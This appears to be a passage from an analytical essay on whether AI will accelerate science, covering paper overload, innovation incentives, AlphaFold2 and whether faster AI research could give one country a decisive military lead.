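The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this possibility in their 2025 essay *Could AI Slow Science?* The number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, so they suggested that producing papers is not what holds science back. They compared using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when traffic is waiting at a tollbooth. The tollbooth stands for human understanding and the institutions that decide which results to trust and build on.

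Their argument replaces experiments in the formula with human attention. If attention stays fixed and the elasticity is low, a flood of AI-written papers adds very little. The papers would slow science down only if they also used up attention that would otherwise go to better work, for instance by swamping reviewers. That seems quite possible in fields where only an expert can judge a result, but it is less likely where a computer can check one, as Lean checks proofs.

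AI could also change which questions researchers ask. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, built a model in which AI helps companies combine distant fields but also helps competitors overtake them sooner. With a little automation, companies attempt more radical inventions. Beyond a certain point, under some conditions, they shift back towards small improvements because competitors would end their monopoly too soon to justify the risk. Progress may still speed up, since small improvements arrive more often.

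Evidence from structural biology is more encouraging. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hill and Stein on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. After the program's release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. A tool that covers every protein seems to have spread attention more widely, whereas researchers who choose their own uses of AI have moved towards popular topics.

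### Military technology

Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* suggests that if AI becomes as capable as human scientists, new bioweapons and automated militaries could arrive in quick succession. Some people go further and claim that whoever first builds a superintelligent system could soon invent weapons no rival could resist.

That claim is most plausible if research needs only thought. In the basic formula, progress depends on m multiplied by T, so a country with a 100-fold increase in research effort would achieve in one year what a country with a 10-fold increase achieved in ten. After a decade, the first country would be 43 years ahead. Against a rival with half as much AI labour, its lead would still be 13 or 14 years' worth of progress, although the rival would take only twice as long to reach any given point.

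With an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra experiments, a 100-fold increase in research labour gives only 14 years of progress in a decade. A rival whose research continued at the normal pace would then be about four years behind, which is unlikely to be decisive. New aircraft, missiles and submarines need prototypes, tests and factories, which should tightly limit how much extra research labour speeds up their development. A country would also have to build a new weapon in large numbers to change the balance of power, and faster invention would not remove that delay.

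Cyberattacks are different, because an attacker can test software cheaply and copy it at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Growth requires automating nearly every link in a chain, whereas an attacker has to break only one. His example is someone using an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

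If AI instead mainly collected neglected findings, a first burst of military inventions could come quickly, but a rival with a similar system could soon find the same ones, because known methods would be enough. Armed forces also have less reason than drug companies to neglect cheap opportunities, because they fund research directly and keep the results. Biological weapons may be an exception, because most governments have renounced them and few scientists have been looking.

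A self-sustaining loop would make a decisive lead more likely, since a small initial advantage could grow into a large one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a single company or government might gain abilities far beyond anyone else's. But they expect fast progress to come first in tasks where results can be checked quickly and cheaply. These include finding flaws in software, but not most of the work of building a new weapon.
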